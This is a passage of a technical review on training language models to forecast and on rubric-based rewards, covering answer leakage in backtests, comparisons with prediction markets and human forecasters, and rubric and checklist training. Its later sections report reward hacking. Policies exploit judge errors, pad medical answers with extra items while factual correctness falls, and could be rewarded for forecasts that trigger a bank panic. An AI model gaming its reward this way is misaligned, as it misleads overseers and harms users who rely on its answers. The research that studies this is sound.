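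Developers who want to use the open web can add more filters, but they lose evidence by doing so. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) restricts searches by date, then has a second model check every result for information from after the cutoff date. This model is given neither the question nor the answer, so it cannot discard a page merely for pointing to the right outcome. Only 40–43% of results pass the check. In an audit of 10,000 results that passed, 1.37% still contained facts from after the cutoff.

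Four models were tested with the filters on 300 questions. They scored 41 to 45 out of 100 without search, 72 to 73 with the date filter alone, and 56 to 61 with both filters. Some of the drop from adding the second filter occurs because it also removes legitimate evidence, such as published schedules. But the drop exceeded 12 points for every model, which is more than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main test. A comparison between two forecasters therefore means little unless both used the same filters.

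Another approach is to check the forecast's reasoning for leaks. TimeSPEC, a system described in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026), splits the written reasoning into single claims and looks up when each became public. It discards claims that became public too late, searches for replacements, and makes the final forecast using only the claims that pass the date check. The researchers measure leakage by rerunning the model with different subsets of claims to see how much each one changes the forecast. With date-filtered search alone, leaked claims accounted for 4.7% to 13.1% of the total influence, depending on the model. TimeSPEC reduced this share by 83–89% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. However, the researchers use much the same procedure to remove leaks as to count them, so neither figure would reflect a leak that the procedure misses.

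### What the model already remembers

Filtering search results doesn't remove outcomes that a model learned in training, and its stated cutoff is an unreliable guide to what it learned. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, and the model normally responded that it had no knowledge of later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. This could have been a good guess, because in October newspapers were already discussing a meeting between the two. A model's release date is a safer limit, because weights that are fixed at release can't contain information about later events.

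Chandak and colleagues followed this rule for testing, using only events after Qwen3's release in April 2025. They were less strict about training, where their questions go back to January 2024. Alibaba has published no cutoff date for Qwen3's original training data, so that data may already contain some of the answers.

The order of training questions can also leak answers. A policy that learns who won an election can more easily answer a question about the primaries later in training. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the policy then practises only short-range forecasts, because it has always just learned what happened up to the previous question. The order may matter little in practice, since Chandak and colleagues saw no notable difference between sorted and shuffled questions.

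The usual test for memorized outcomes compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff, and counts a decline as evidence of leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this test is uninformative. It scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, because a model's background knowledge is fresher for events soon after its cutoff. OpenForecaster-8B's accuracy also fell gradually from May to August 2025, which may have the same cause.

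Even partial memories matter a great deal. Suppose a memory moves an honest forecast a fraction $w$ of the way towards the true outcome. The remaining error is $1-w$ times the honest error, and the Brier score squares it, so the score improves by a share

$$1-(1-w)^2 = w(2-w).$$

A forecast of 0.3, made without any memory of the outcome, has a Brier score of 0.49 if the event happened. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to 1, to 0.65, lowers the score to about 0.12, which is three quarters of the improvement that a perfect memory would bring.

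Zhang and Stadie prove that scores and outcomes alone cannot separate leakage from legitimate knowledge, and propose two ways to add outside information. If the model's training cutoff is known, legitimate knowledge should fade smoothly across it while memorized outcomes should stop abruptly, so a sudden rise in error at that date measures the leakage near it. The tester can instead compare the model with another that cannot have seen the outcomes but whose background knowledge fades at a similar rate. Any extra decline in the first model's performance estimates its leakage, which the tester can add back to its Brier score.

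They checked the method by planting leaks. They trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same documents, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. A single such document improved the Brier score on its question by about 0.01, and 64 of them improved it by 0.063. The method detected the planted leak at the correct date and found no leak in the clean copy.

Among current commercial models, they found one clear case, a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025. The tests could not reliably detect jumps below about 0.05, or 0.1 for some models, so the other results rule out only large leaks. An undetected leak could be larger than the improvement Turtel and colleagues got from forecasting training, which was about 0.02 in GPT-OSS-120B's Brier score. But the model has the same leaked knowledge before and after training, so comparing the two versions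 should cancel much of the effect.

### Training on events that have not happened yet

The alternative to checking for all these leaks is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a wait of about a day. It reads 72 websites and fills in templates to produce about 2,000 yes/no questions a day, such as whether the high in Dallas will be 84–85°F on a given date. It then picks 500 that cover a balanced range of subjects.

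At 20:00 the policy searches the web and makes four forecasts for each question, which the system stores. At 20:30 the next day the system collects the outcomes, calculates Brier rewards and updates the policy with GRPO. It discards questions that have no retrievable answer by then, on average 35.65% of the total, because a website has not been updated or an event was postponed or cancelled.

Han and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days and tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved from day to day, though the paper charts these gains without giving exact figures. The models also improved on multiple-choice and numerical questions, which they had not been trained on. The experiment shows that learning from live outcomes works, but not that it beats backtesting, since there was no comparison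 with training on the same number of past questions.

At about 320 usable questions a day, live training would need more than five months to collect as many questions as OpenForesight contains. The one-day limit also excludes most questions behind business decisions, such as how many customers a price rise will drive away within six months. An outcome that does not exist yet cannot leak, but Han and colleagues did not block access to prediction markets, so the policy can still look up the odds there. Some of the improvement may come from learning to copy those odds.

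Another way to avoid the wait is to reward the research process instead of the outcome. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) presents rubrics as a source of quick feedback. As with the graded pricing memo, a forecaster can then score well and still be wrong.

### Events that never become news

Questions that leak nothing can still misrepresent how often events happen, because newspapers seldom mention what did not happen. Suppose a storm threatens 100 school districts and 10 close their schools. Reporters cover all 10 closures but only 2 of the 90 districts that stay open. Questions written from these 12 articles resolve yes 83% of the time, although only 10% of the districts closed their schools. A proper scoring rule would not correct this bias, because it rewards the probability that fits the training questions and so would push the policy towards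 83%.

Businesses that fail also drop out of the news. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that closes early in 2025. It would have been sensible to ask beforehand what its third-quarter revenue would be, and the right answer would have been zero, but few articles mention the company after it closes, so the question never gets written. Some dataset builders add copies of questions, altered to resolve the opposite way, but these tend to be just as oddly specific as the originals.

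Asking "who" or "which" instead of "whether" removes the bias towards yes, but the question still implies that something happened. One of OpenForesight's validation questions asks which country will face a new 25% American tariff by 30 July 2025, which reveals that some country will. In *FutureSim*, which uses a refined version of the same pipeline, DeepSeek V4 Pro lost points because it often predicted outcomes such as "no new appointment". Such forecasts would often be right outside a dataset made from news. A policy trained on these questions learns to choose among possible events but gets little practice in judging whether anything will happen.

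Live questions largely avoid this problem because the system writes them before the outcome. FutureWorld still has a milder form of it because it discards unresolved questions, including those about postponed or cancelled events.

Simulated worlds offer a complete record of events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations trade, fight and develop technology. The forecaster reads a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and predicts what will happen in later turns. No website contains the answers, and the program's record is complete enough to show whether an event failed to happen. The benchmark has 4,655 yes/no questions, but they come from 10 templates and 11 games, and all of them concern a world that follows the rules of Freeciv.

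## What forecasting training has achieved and which tasks it reaches

Training on resolved questions has enabled fairly small models to forecast as well as much larger general-purpose ones. The trained models still did worse than prediction markets in the experiments that compared them. Nearly all the evidence comes from events that settle within a few months.

### How much the gain depends on research

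Mantic, which builds AI forecasting systems, trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen before a given date. In March 2026, it described the run in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Other models researched each question before training began, and GPT-OSS-120B received a summary of their findings in its prompt. It then described several scenarios for when the event might next happen, each with a spread of dates and a weight. Together, the weighted scenarios gave the probability that the event would happen before the deadline. Mantic used the Brier reward and left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

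The test questions came from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters in the second quarter of 2025. The score is $100(1+\log_2 p)$, where $p$ is the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, so always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. This rise is equivalent to moving $p$ from about 65% to 69% on every question. Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved yes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

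Mantic also trained the model without the research or the scenario tools. That run gained only 3 points, and the trained model never reached the score that the untrained model got with both. This fits the arithmetic of the Brier score, since training on fixed prompts can reduce the loss from misjudging evidence but not the loss from lacking it. For example, when asked whether the United States will attack Venezuela, a model without news can learn from training how rarely such attacks happen, but not that warships are gathering in the Caribbean. It is unclear, though, how much of the 4-point difference comes from information, because the weaker run also lacked the tools.

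The test may overstate the trained model's forecasting ability. The model's training questions ran to December 2025, months past the test period, so it could have learned some later consequences of the events in the test. The effect is probably small, since the model learns from each question only through a reward.

The trained model also made different errors from other models, so its forecasts were useful in combination with theirs. On the test questions, the best-scoring mix of five forecasts had two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

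### Training a model to do its own research

If fixed research limits what a policy can learn, an obvious next step is to let it search. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen3.5 model up to ten steps per question, including three web searches. The model could also read pages and look up financial data, and leak filters applied to all of these tools. They trained it with GRPO on 2,113 Polymarket questions, using each question once, and tested it on 265 later ones. Every model in the comparison had the same tools, and none could see the market price.

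| Forecaster | Brier score, all 265 questions | Brier score, 104 most uncertain questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.254 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Market price | 0.189 | 0.232 |

The trained model scored better than Opus 4.5 and three other commercial models, at about 5% of Opus's cost per question, but slightly worse than always answering 50%. Afifi and colleagues scored each unanswered question as 0.25, so a model that declined every question would have ranked first.

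The lead over Opus is also too small to show which model is better. If two forecasts typically differ by 0.1 on events with roughly even odds, the average gap in their scores over 265 questions has a standard error of about 0.006, three times the lead of 0.002. The result shows that a cheap model can match an expensive one under these conditions, but not that either is a good forecaster.

A model's forecasts can be informative even if it scores above 0.25. A forecaster that picks the right side two times in three but always gives it a 95% probability scores 0.30. If it gave 67% instead, it would score 0.22. The questions were also hard, because Afifi and colleagues dropped those with a market price below 10% or above 90%. The leak filters sometimes left little to read. In one published example, the question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026.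 Two of Opus's three searches returned nothing, and the filter rejected a Wikipedia page. Opus forecast 35% when the market price was 11%, and no meeting took place.

Training mostly improved how the model used the information it found, as in Ye and colleagues' experiment. The model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions it answered rose from 79% to nearly 100%. It also made fewer search attempts, down from 3.8 to 2.25 per question.

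Afifi and colleagues hid the market price from the models because its effect would have obscured all the others. When models were given the price, they all scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189, and none reliably beat it. Removing the price worsened the commercial models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times any effect of training. Comparing a model that has the price with one that doesn't is therefore a poor measure of forecasting skill.

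The same problem affects ForecastBench, a benchmark whose prompts for market questions include the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared 527 forecasters with the price they had been shown. It found that 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

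Mantic has since trained a model to do both the research and the forecasting. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (November 2026) reports that the agent was about as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on its medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost. The test used 200 numerical questions asked after the base model's knowledge cutoff.

Finding enough good questions was a major obstacle. Prediction sites resolved about 848,000 numerical questions in 2026, but only about 3,900 remained after Mantic removed duplicates and questions about sports, weather, cryptocurrency prices and trivia. Mantic therefore generated 45,000 questions from news. To reduce the noise in single outcomes, it also based part of the reward on forecasts from a group of leading models. That part is highest when the agent agrees with the group, so the agent is trained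 partly to match other models' forecasts.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

In the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, two AI systems, one of them Mantic's, finished ahead of all 600-plus human forecasters for the first time. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), written while the contest was still running, cautions that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

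Metaculus runs a closer comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher than the bots, a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from them. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment.

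Little of this progress clearly comes from forecasting-specific training. Mantic had already beaten most of the professionals in the fall 2025 Metaculus Cup using models without such training. The agent it described in November 2026 cannot have competed in the summer Cup, because its base model has a knowledge cutoff of 15 September, though Mantic may have entered an earlier trained model. Cassi, the top system on ForecastBench in July, searches for evidence and combines forecasts from several models, and the Forecasting Research Institute's description of it mentions no special training. Torchcast, which led a preliminary ranking, combines commercial models with some it trained itself.

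Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, which covers 39 developers from the fall 2025 bot tournament, also concludes that the design of the software around the model makes a much larger difference when everyone uses leading models. So far, the clearest benefit of forecasting training is that it lets a cheap model do what an expensive one already could.

### Whether the skill carries over

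Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster-8B, without articles to consult, on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, while GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro contain difficult exam questions. Forecasting training improved the model's calibration on all three, meaning its stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely. A developer could use this to reduce false answers, for example by substituting "I do not know" for any answer with confidence below 10%.

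The improvements may come from the scoring formula rather than from forecasting, since Damani and colleagues got similar improvements by using the same formula on ordinary questions. A fair test would be to train a second copy of the model on exam questions with the same reward and compare the two. Better calibration also adds no knowledge, since a model can learn that it is often wrong about chemistry without learning any chemistry.

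In Chandak and colleagues' tests, skill at free-form forecasting questions did not carry over to yes/no questions. But Mantic's agent, which was trained on generated questions, also improved on questions from public prediction sites.

Chandak and colleagues, Afifi and colleagues, and Mantic in its March run all tested their models on questions with recorded answers, so none of these results shows whether a trained forecaster makes better plans or gives better advice. A more direct test would compare the profits a model makes running the same simulated business before and after forecasting training.

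### From a forecast to a decision

Many useful business estimates already fit the method. Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament included a question on how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Firms make similar estimates of sales, late payments and delivery dates, and can find the answers in their own records within months.

Choosing what to do is harder, because it requires knowing what would happen under each option. de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that decision makers struggle to use the probability of an outcome without knowing why it is likely and what would change it. Panels of human forecasters are often too slow and expensive to explore many alternatives, which AI can do cheaply.

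As a demonstration, Mantic's agent made 100,000 forecasts of 2027 revenue and earnings for S&P 500 companies under 50 scenarios. The forecasts came in pairs, one assuming the scenario happens and one assuming it doesn't. Only one forecast in each pair can ever be compared with an outcome, so there is no way to check the difference between the two, which is what a planner would most want to know.

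Even when the condition in a question is met, the outcome can teach the wrong lesson. Take the firm that is considering a price of $50, and suppose a trainer collects past cases in which similar firms raised their prices. Half of all such firms have strong demand and half have weak demand, as follows:

| Demand | Chance that managers raise the price | Chance of heavy customer losses after a rise |
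|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 10% |
| Weak | 20% | 60% |

Among the firms that raised their prices, 80% had strong demand, so heavy losses followed in $0.8\times10\%+0.2\times60\%=20\%$ of cases. If the prompt doesn't reveal demand, a proper scoring rule rewards a forecast of 20%, which is perfectly calibrated for the past cases. But a firm that raises its price without knowing its own demand faces a risk of $0.5\times10\%+0.5\times60\%=35\%$, so the forecast misleads it.

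The gap disappears if the prompt includes everything the managers knew about demand, though much of that may never have been written down. Another solution is to randomize the decision. If the firm offers $50 to a random half of its new customers and $40 to the rest, its records will show the effect of the price, and a forecast of that effect can be scored. This works for prices and web pages, but not for a decision such as a merger, which a firm can't randomize across customers.

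If managers avoid every option with a bad forecast, they never find out which of those forecasts were too pessimistic. They could occasionally pick an option at random and give its outcome more weight in training, to make up for how rarely it is tried. But an option chosen 5% of the time would need its reward multiplied by 20, which would make an already noisy signal much noisier.

### Distant and rare events

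Backtesting is poorly suited to long-range forecasts. Test questions for Mantic's November agent could draw on only about ten weeks of events after its knowledge cutoff. Afifi and colleagues used forecasts made 7 to 90 days ahead. Training on five-year forecasts without leaking the answers would require a base model whose knowledge ends at least five years ago, and such a model would be far weaker than current ones.

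Forecasts can be checked for consistency before their outcomes are known. For example, the chance that something happens by 2027 can't be higher than the chance that it happens by 2028. If a model's forecasts break such rules, a trader could in principle make a guaranteed profit by betting against them. Chandak and colleagues applied a measure based on this idea to questions up to 2028, and found that forecasting training improved scores on it by 44%. Consistent forecasts tend to be more accurate, but even perfectly consistent forecasts can all be wrong.

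A forecast of a rare event can be wrong enough to cause a bad decision and still barely affect the score. Suppose an outage would cost a firm $10 million and a backup system costs $50,000. If the chance of an outage is 1%, the expected loss is $100,000 and the backup is worth buying. At 0.1%, the expected loss is only $10,000 and the backup isn't worth buying. If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% worsens the expected Brier score by only $0.009^2$, or about 0.00008. The log score penalizes this error more heavily, but mostly in the one case in a hundred when the outage happens. A trainer would need hundreds of comparable cases to see the difference reliably, and for many disasters there are only a few.

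### Forecasts that change the outcome

Backtests score forecasts that nobody acted on. Suppose a shop has an 80% chance of running out of a product if nobody intervenes, and every 10 percentage points in the forecast lead the manager to order enough extra stock to cut that chance by 6 points. A policy trained on past records learns to forecast 80%. Once the manager starts acting on the forecasts, the real chance falls to 32%, so the forecast looks badly wrong because the manager heeded it. A forecast of 50% would be accurate, since the extra orders would cut the chance by 30 points, to 50%.

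Training on live outcomes would expose the policy to such effects, but it could also reward harmful ones. For example, depositors might watch a forecast of whether their bank will fail, and their reaction might make the chance of failure 20% plus 0.6 times the forecast. A forecast of 50% would then be exactly right, with an expected Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A forecast of 100% would cause a panic that raises the chance of failure to 80%, while a forecast of 0% would calm depositors and lower it to 20%. Both would have an expected score of 0.20, so the policy would get a higher reward for either false forecast than for the accurate one, and the same reward whether it made the bank more or less likely to fail.

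## Splitting open-ended work into criteria that can each be checked

Trainers can score a forecast against what eventually happens. The quality of a memo, a research plan or a piece of medical advice is harder to check against a single outcome, so trainers split such work into parts and check each one. They use rubrics for a finished product, checkpoints for the stages of a long task, and process rewards for the individual steps of an argument.

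### A market-entry memo in eight criteria

Suppose a Dutch maker of cargo bikes asks for a memo on whether to start selling in Denmark. It supplies a market report, its rivals' price lists and its own costs. An experienced manager might write this rubric:

| The memo... | Type |
|---|---|
| 1. states how many cargo bikes Danes bought last year | Fact |
| 2. names the three largest rivals and their prices | Fact |
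| 3. states the cost of delivering a bike to Denmark | Fact |
| 4. works out that the firm must sell 1,200 bikes a year to break even | Fact |
| 5. makes a realistic estimate of the firm's sales | Judgment |
| 6. gives fair consideration to selling through a Danish distributor | Judgment |
| 7. picks out the risks that matter most | Judgment |
| 8. ends with a recommendation that follows from the evidence | Judgment |

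For criteria about facts, the manager can write the right answer into the criterion, so that the model judge only has to compare the response with it. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) recommends this. For criteria that require judgment, the judge has to decide what "realistic" or "fair" means. The manager could replace criterion 6 with "mentions a Danish distributor", which is easy to check, but one dismissive sentence would then satisfy it.

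No criterion tests whether the firm would succeed in Denmark, or whether it should have asked about Germany instead. The rubric also misses false claims on subjects it doesn't cover, and a memo can meet all eight criteria even if its main point doesn't appear until page 14.

### The average score and the full pass rate

Let $c_j$ be 1 if the judge finds criterion $j$ met and 0 if not, and let $w_j$ be the criterion's weight. The weighted rubric score is

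$$R=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a weight of 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. The full pass rate is stricter, because it counts a piece of work only if it meets every criterion. Over $N$ pieces of work, it is

$$P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_j c_{ij}.$$

If a rubric has ten criteria and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, its average score is 90%. The chance that it meets all ten is only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, and with twenty criteria it would be 12%. In practice failures tend to cluster, because a model that misreads a request will miss several criteria at once. Clustering raises the chance of meeting every criterion for the same average score.

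Mehta and colleagues' benchmark has 75 professional requests, each with 10 to 40 criteria. In June 2026, the best of 18 models met every criterion on 40.4% of the requests. With the typical 19 criteria per request, a model could get that result by meeting each criterion about 95% of the time.

The average usually makes a better training reward, because full passes can be too rare to learn from. A policy that meets each of ten criteria 60% of the time fully passes only 0.6% of attempts, so about 95% of groups of eight attempts contain no full pass. But with averaging, passing easy criteria can make up for a serious failure. If the cargo-bike memo estimates sales of 500 bikes, well below the break-even point of 1,200, and still recommends entering Denmark, it fails only criterion 8 and scores 88%.

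### Checkpoints and reasoning steps

*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. A typical task is to find a potato, heat it and put it on a table. When only the finished task earned a reward, 39–47% of rollouts completed at least one stage but earned nothing because they failed later.

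They gave rewards for changes that the simulator reports, such as picking up the potato. If a rollout reaches a checkpoint at step $t_k$, each step $t$ in the stage leading up to it earns

$$r_t = R\,\gamma^{\,t_k-t},$$

where $R$ is the checkpoint's reward and $\gamma$ is 0.95. With $R=1$ and a first checkpoint at step 5, step 5 earns 1 and step 1 earns 0.81. The method compares these rewards only among rollouts that reached the same checkpoint, then adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage. A good start therefore keeps some credit even if the rollout fails later. On tasks that need more than seven steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 92.9% of the time, against 53.5% with ordinary GRPO.

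Software work offers similar checkpoints. *SWE-MILE* (2026) rewards a policy for inspecting the relevant files and for passing tests. It bases the reward on changes in progress, so a policy gains nothing by breaking tests and repairing them. Going from three passing tests to five, back to three and up to five again earns $2-2+2=2$, the same as going straight to five. A policy might still earn the reward for inspecting files by opening all of them. *HIPIF* (2026) only penalizes clear errors, such as repeating an action that has just produced the same result. Where no program records the state, *OS-Themis* (2026) has one model choose milestones in a recording of computer use and another verify them, so the reward is again subject to the judge's errors.

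Before 2025, researchers scored individual reasoning steps with process reward models trained on labels for each step of a solution, but the labels were expensive and policies could exploit the learned scores. *Milestones over Outcome* (2026) instead has the policy write down intermediate results in geometry problems and compares each with a known value. For example, a triangle with base 6 and height 4 has an area of 12. A rollout that wrongly finds a base of 8 and a height of 3 also gets 12, so checking only the final answer gives it full marks, while averaging over the base, height and area gives it one third. This could work for the break-even calculation in the memo, but there is no list of correct intermediate steps for deciding which risks matter most.

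### Results of training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions, then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They also compared sources of feedback on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They trained on 3,500 conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

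| What the judge used in training | Test score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the three rubric runs, the judge read all the criteria and gave one overall rating. This worked better in the main experiments than adding up separate verdicts. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also graded the main tests, so part of the gain may come from answers that suit this judge. However, rubric training beat plain ratings by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, whose multiple-choice questions have answer keys.

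In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) made checklists for 130,000 real user requests. Small models answered each request, and a larger model wrote the checklist by listing ways such answers could fail. The larger model then scored new answers on each item, helped by a program when the item could be checked exactly, such as a letter count. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers. On InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, it rose from meeting 78.1% of requirements to 84.1%. Training with the same judge but no checklist lowered the figure to 76.1%, so the gain came from the checklists.

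Checklist training was the only method tested that improved all five benchmarks, though one reward model did much better on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat. In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the researchers gave every checklist an extra criterion requiring a direct reply without unnecessary material.

The best evidence from human experts concerns research plans. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used a model to extract a research goal and ten criteria from each of 6,872 machine learning papers. The model being trained received only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of it from before training graded the plan, and counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan satisfied both the criterion and seven general guidelines, such as being specific and cost-efficient.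 A plan that met every criterion earned one point, and any plan longer than 750 words lost one point.

Twenty-five experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 new goals. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and gave its plans an average rating of 7.9 out of 10, up from 7.3 before training. They expected its plans to produce better research results but found them less clear and less feasible in most comparisons. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study measures expert opinion, not research success.

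The strongest 2026 results on transfer come from Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, a company that sells human-written training data. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 900 tasks with expert rubrics. On held-out tasks, the share of criteria the model met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost level with a Qwen3 model about 60 times its size. Its full pass rate also rose by 8.4 and 10.1 percentage points on two benchmarks designed by other teams. One of these benchmarks tests long conversations, although the training tasks were all single requests. These figures come from one training run. Mehta and colleagues also report gains outside the training set for a larger model trained with rubrics in CoreCraft, a simulated company.

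### Who writes the criteria

Experts can work out what a request means before deciding how to grade it. Mehta and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarizing an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based only on the literal request would reward beginner vocabulary lists, even though the user is already fluent. Their experts also test each criterion by editing an answer so that the correct verdict changes, then checking that the judge's verdict changes too. When one criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, the judge counted "his heart" as a violation, so the expert defined alliteration more precisely.

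Mehta and colleagues cite a gap of roughly 27 percentage points in accuracy between human-written and model-written rubrics with the same judge. Yet in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, a model with a reference answer wrote rubrics that worked about as well as those written by physicians. The two findings are compatible if models mainly lack knowledge of what a good answer contains, since a reference answer supplies it. Research papers seem to supply it too, as experts in Goel and colleagues' study rated 84% of the criteria extracted from papers as necessary for a good plan.

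A source document can also make a rubric too narrow. In one of Goel and colleagues' published examples, the task is to propose a way to improve software documentation automatically. The criteria require a trial-and-error method and a rule for stopping when successive versions become similar. Neither appears in the stated goal, and a good plan that worked differently would lose points.

### How well model judges agree with people

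Model judges agree fairly well on narrow criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared possible training judges with the majority verdict of a panel of three leading models. GPT-OSS-120B matched the panel on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini, a popular cheap judge, matched it on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model matched it on 62% in medicine, and in almost all its errors, it passed a criterion that the panel had failed. The panel's members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

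Models agree with experts much less about the quality of a whole piece of work. A jury of three leading models, following the same instructions as Goel and colleagues' experts, agreed with them at a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such a jury can detect an average improvement across many plans but is often wrong about a single plan.

Some validation studies report higher agreement between model judges and people. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), all five human reviewers endorsed the judge's score on 88.6% of 254 criteria, but they had read the score and its explanation first, and accepting a plausible score is easier than reaching the same one independently. Clarifying the rubrics may not help much, since *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that this increased agreement among model judges but not their agreement with people.

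Policies learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly passed by the training judge that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge in medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The most common error was passing a criterion that was only partly met, as if the cargo-bike memo passed for naming its rivals without giving their prices. In *MetaRubric* (2026), judges also gave credit for information that was absent, and the training reward rose while the answers' rubric scores from stronger judges fell.

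### When the parts improve and the whole gets worse

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a Qwen2.5-7B model before and after rubric training in medicine with the stronger training judge. A panel of leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when not given it. On seven-point scales, completeness improved by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

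The rubrics' weighting may be one reason. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted material. After training, answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal using criteria that physicians wrote and the trainers kept out of training. Rubric training raised a small Qwen3 model's score on the detailed HealthBench criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score on the physicians' separate criteria for appropriate advice from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One of them required the answer not to bury the referral to a doctor.

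The weighted sum helps explain this, because a reminder to drink water can add as much to the reward as a correct decision about urgency and is far easier to produce. The researchers tested the incentive before any training by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

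They then grouped related criteria so that an answer earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, whereas shortening the answers recovered almost none. In the cargo-bike rubric, the manager could group the break-even point, the sales estimate and the recommendation. The memo that contradicts its own figures would then score 5 out of 8 instead of 7. Their full method also adds conditions that cancel a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. With this method, appropriateness reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score.

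Language models did the grading in both studies, so neither shows directly that doctors would prefer the untrained model. The results also vary by field in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where two judges without rubrics preferred the untrained model in medicine but almost always preferred the trained one in writing.

Rubric training has done better when people have compared answers directly. The experts in Goel and colleagues' study preferred the trained model's plans, perhaps partly because the word limit prevented the padding seen in medicine. In a blind audit of 100 science questions in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the human auditor preferred the trained model's answers on 72 and the base model's on 6. But the auditor could see the rubric's headings, which may have drawn attention to the qualities training had rewarded.

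### Changing, comparing and hiding

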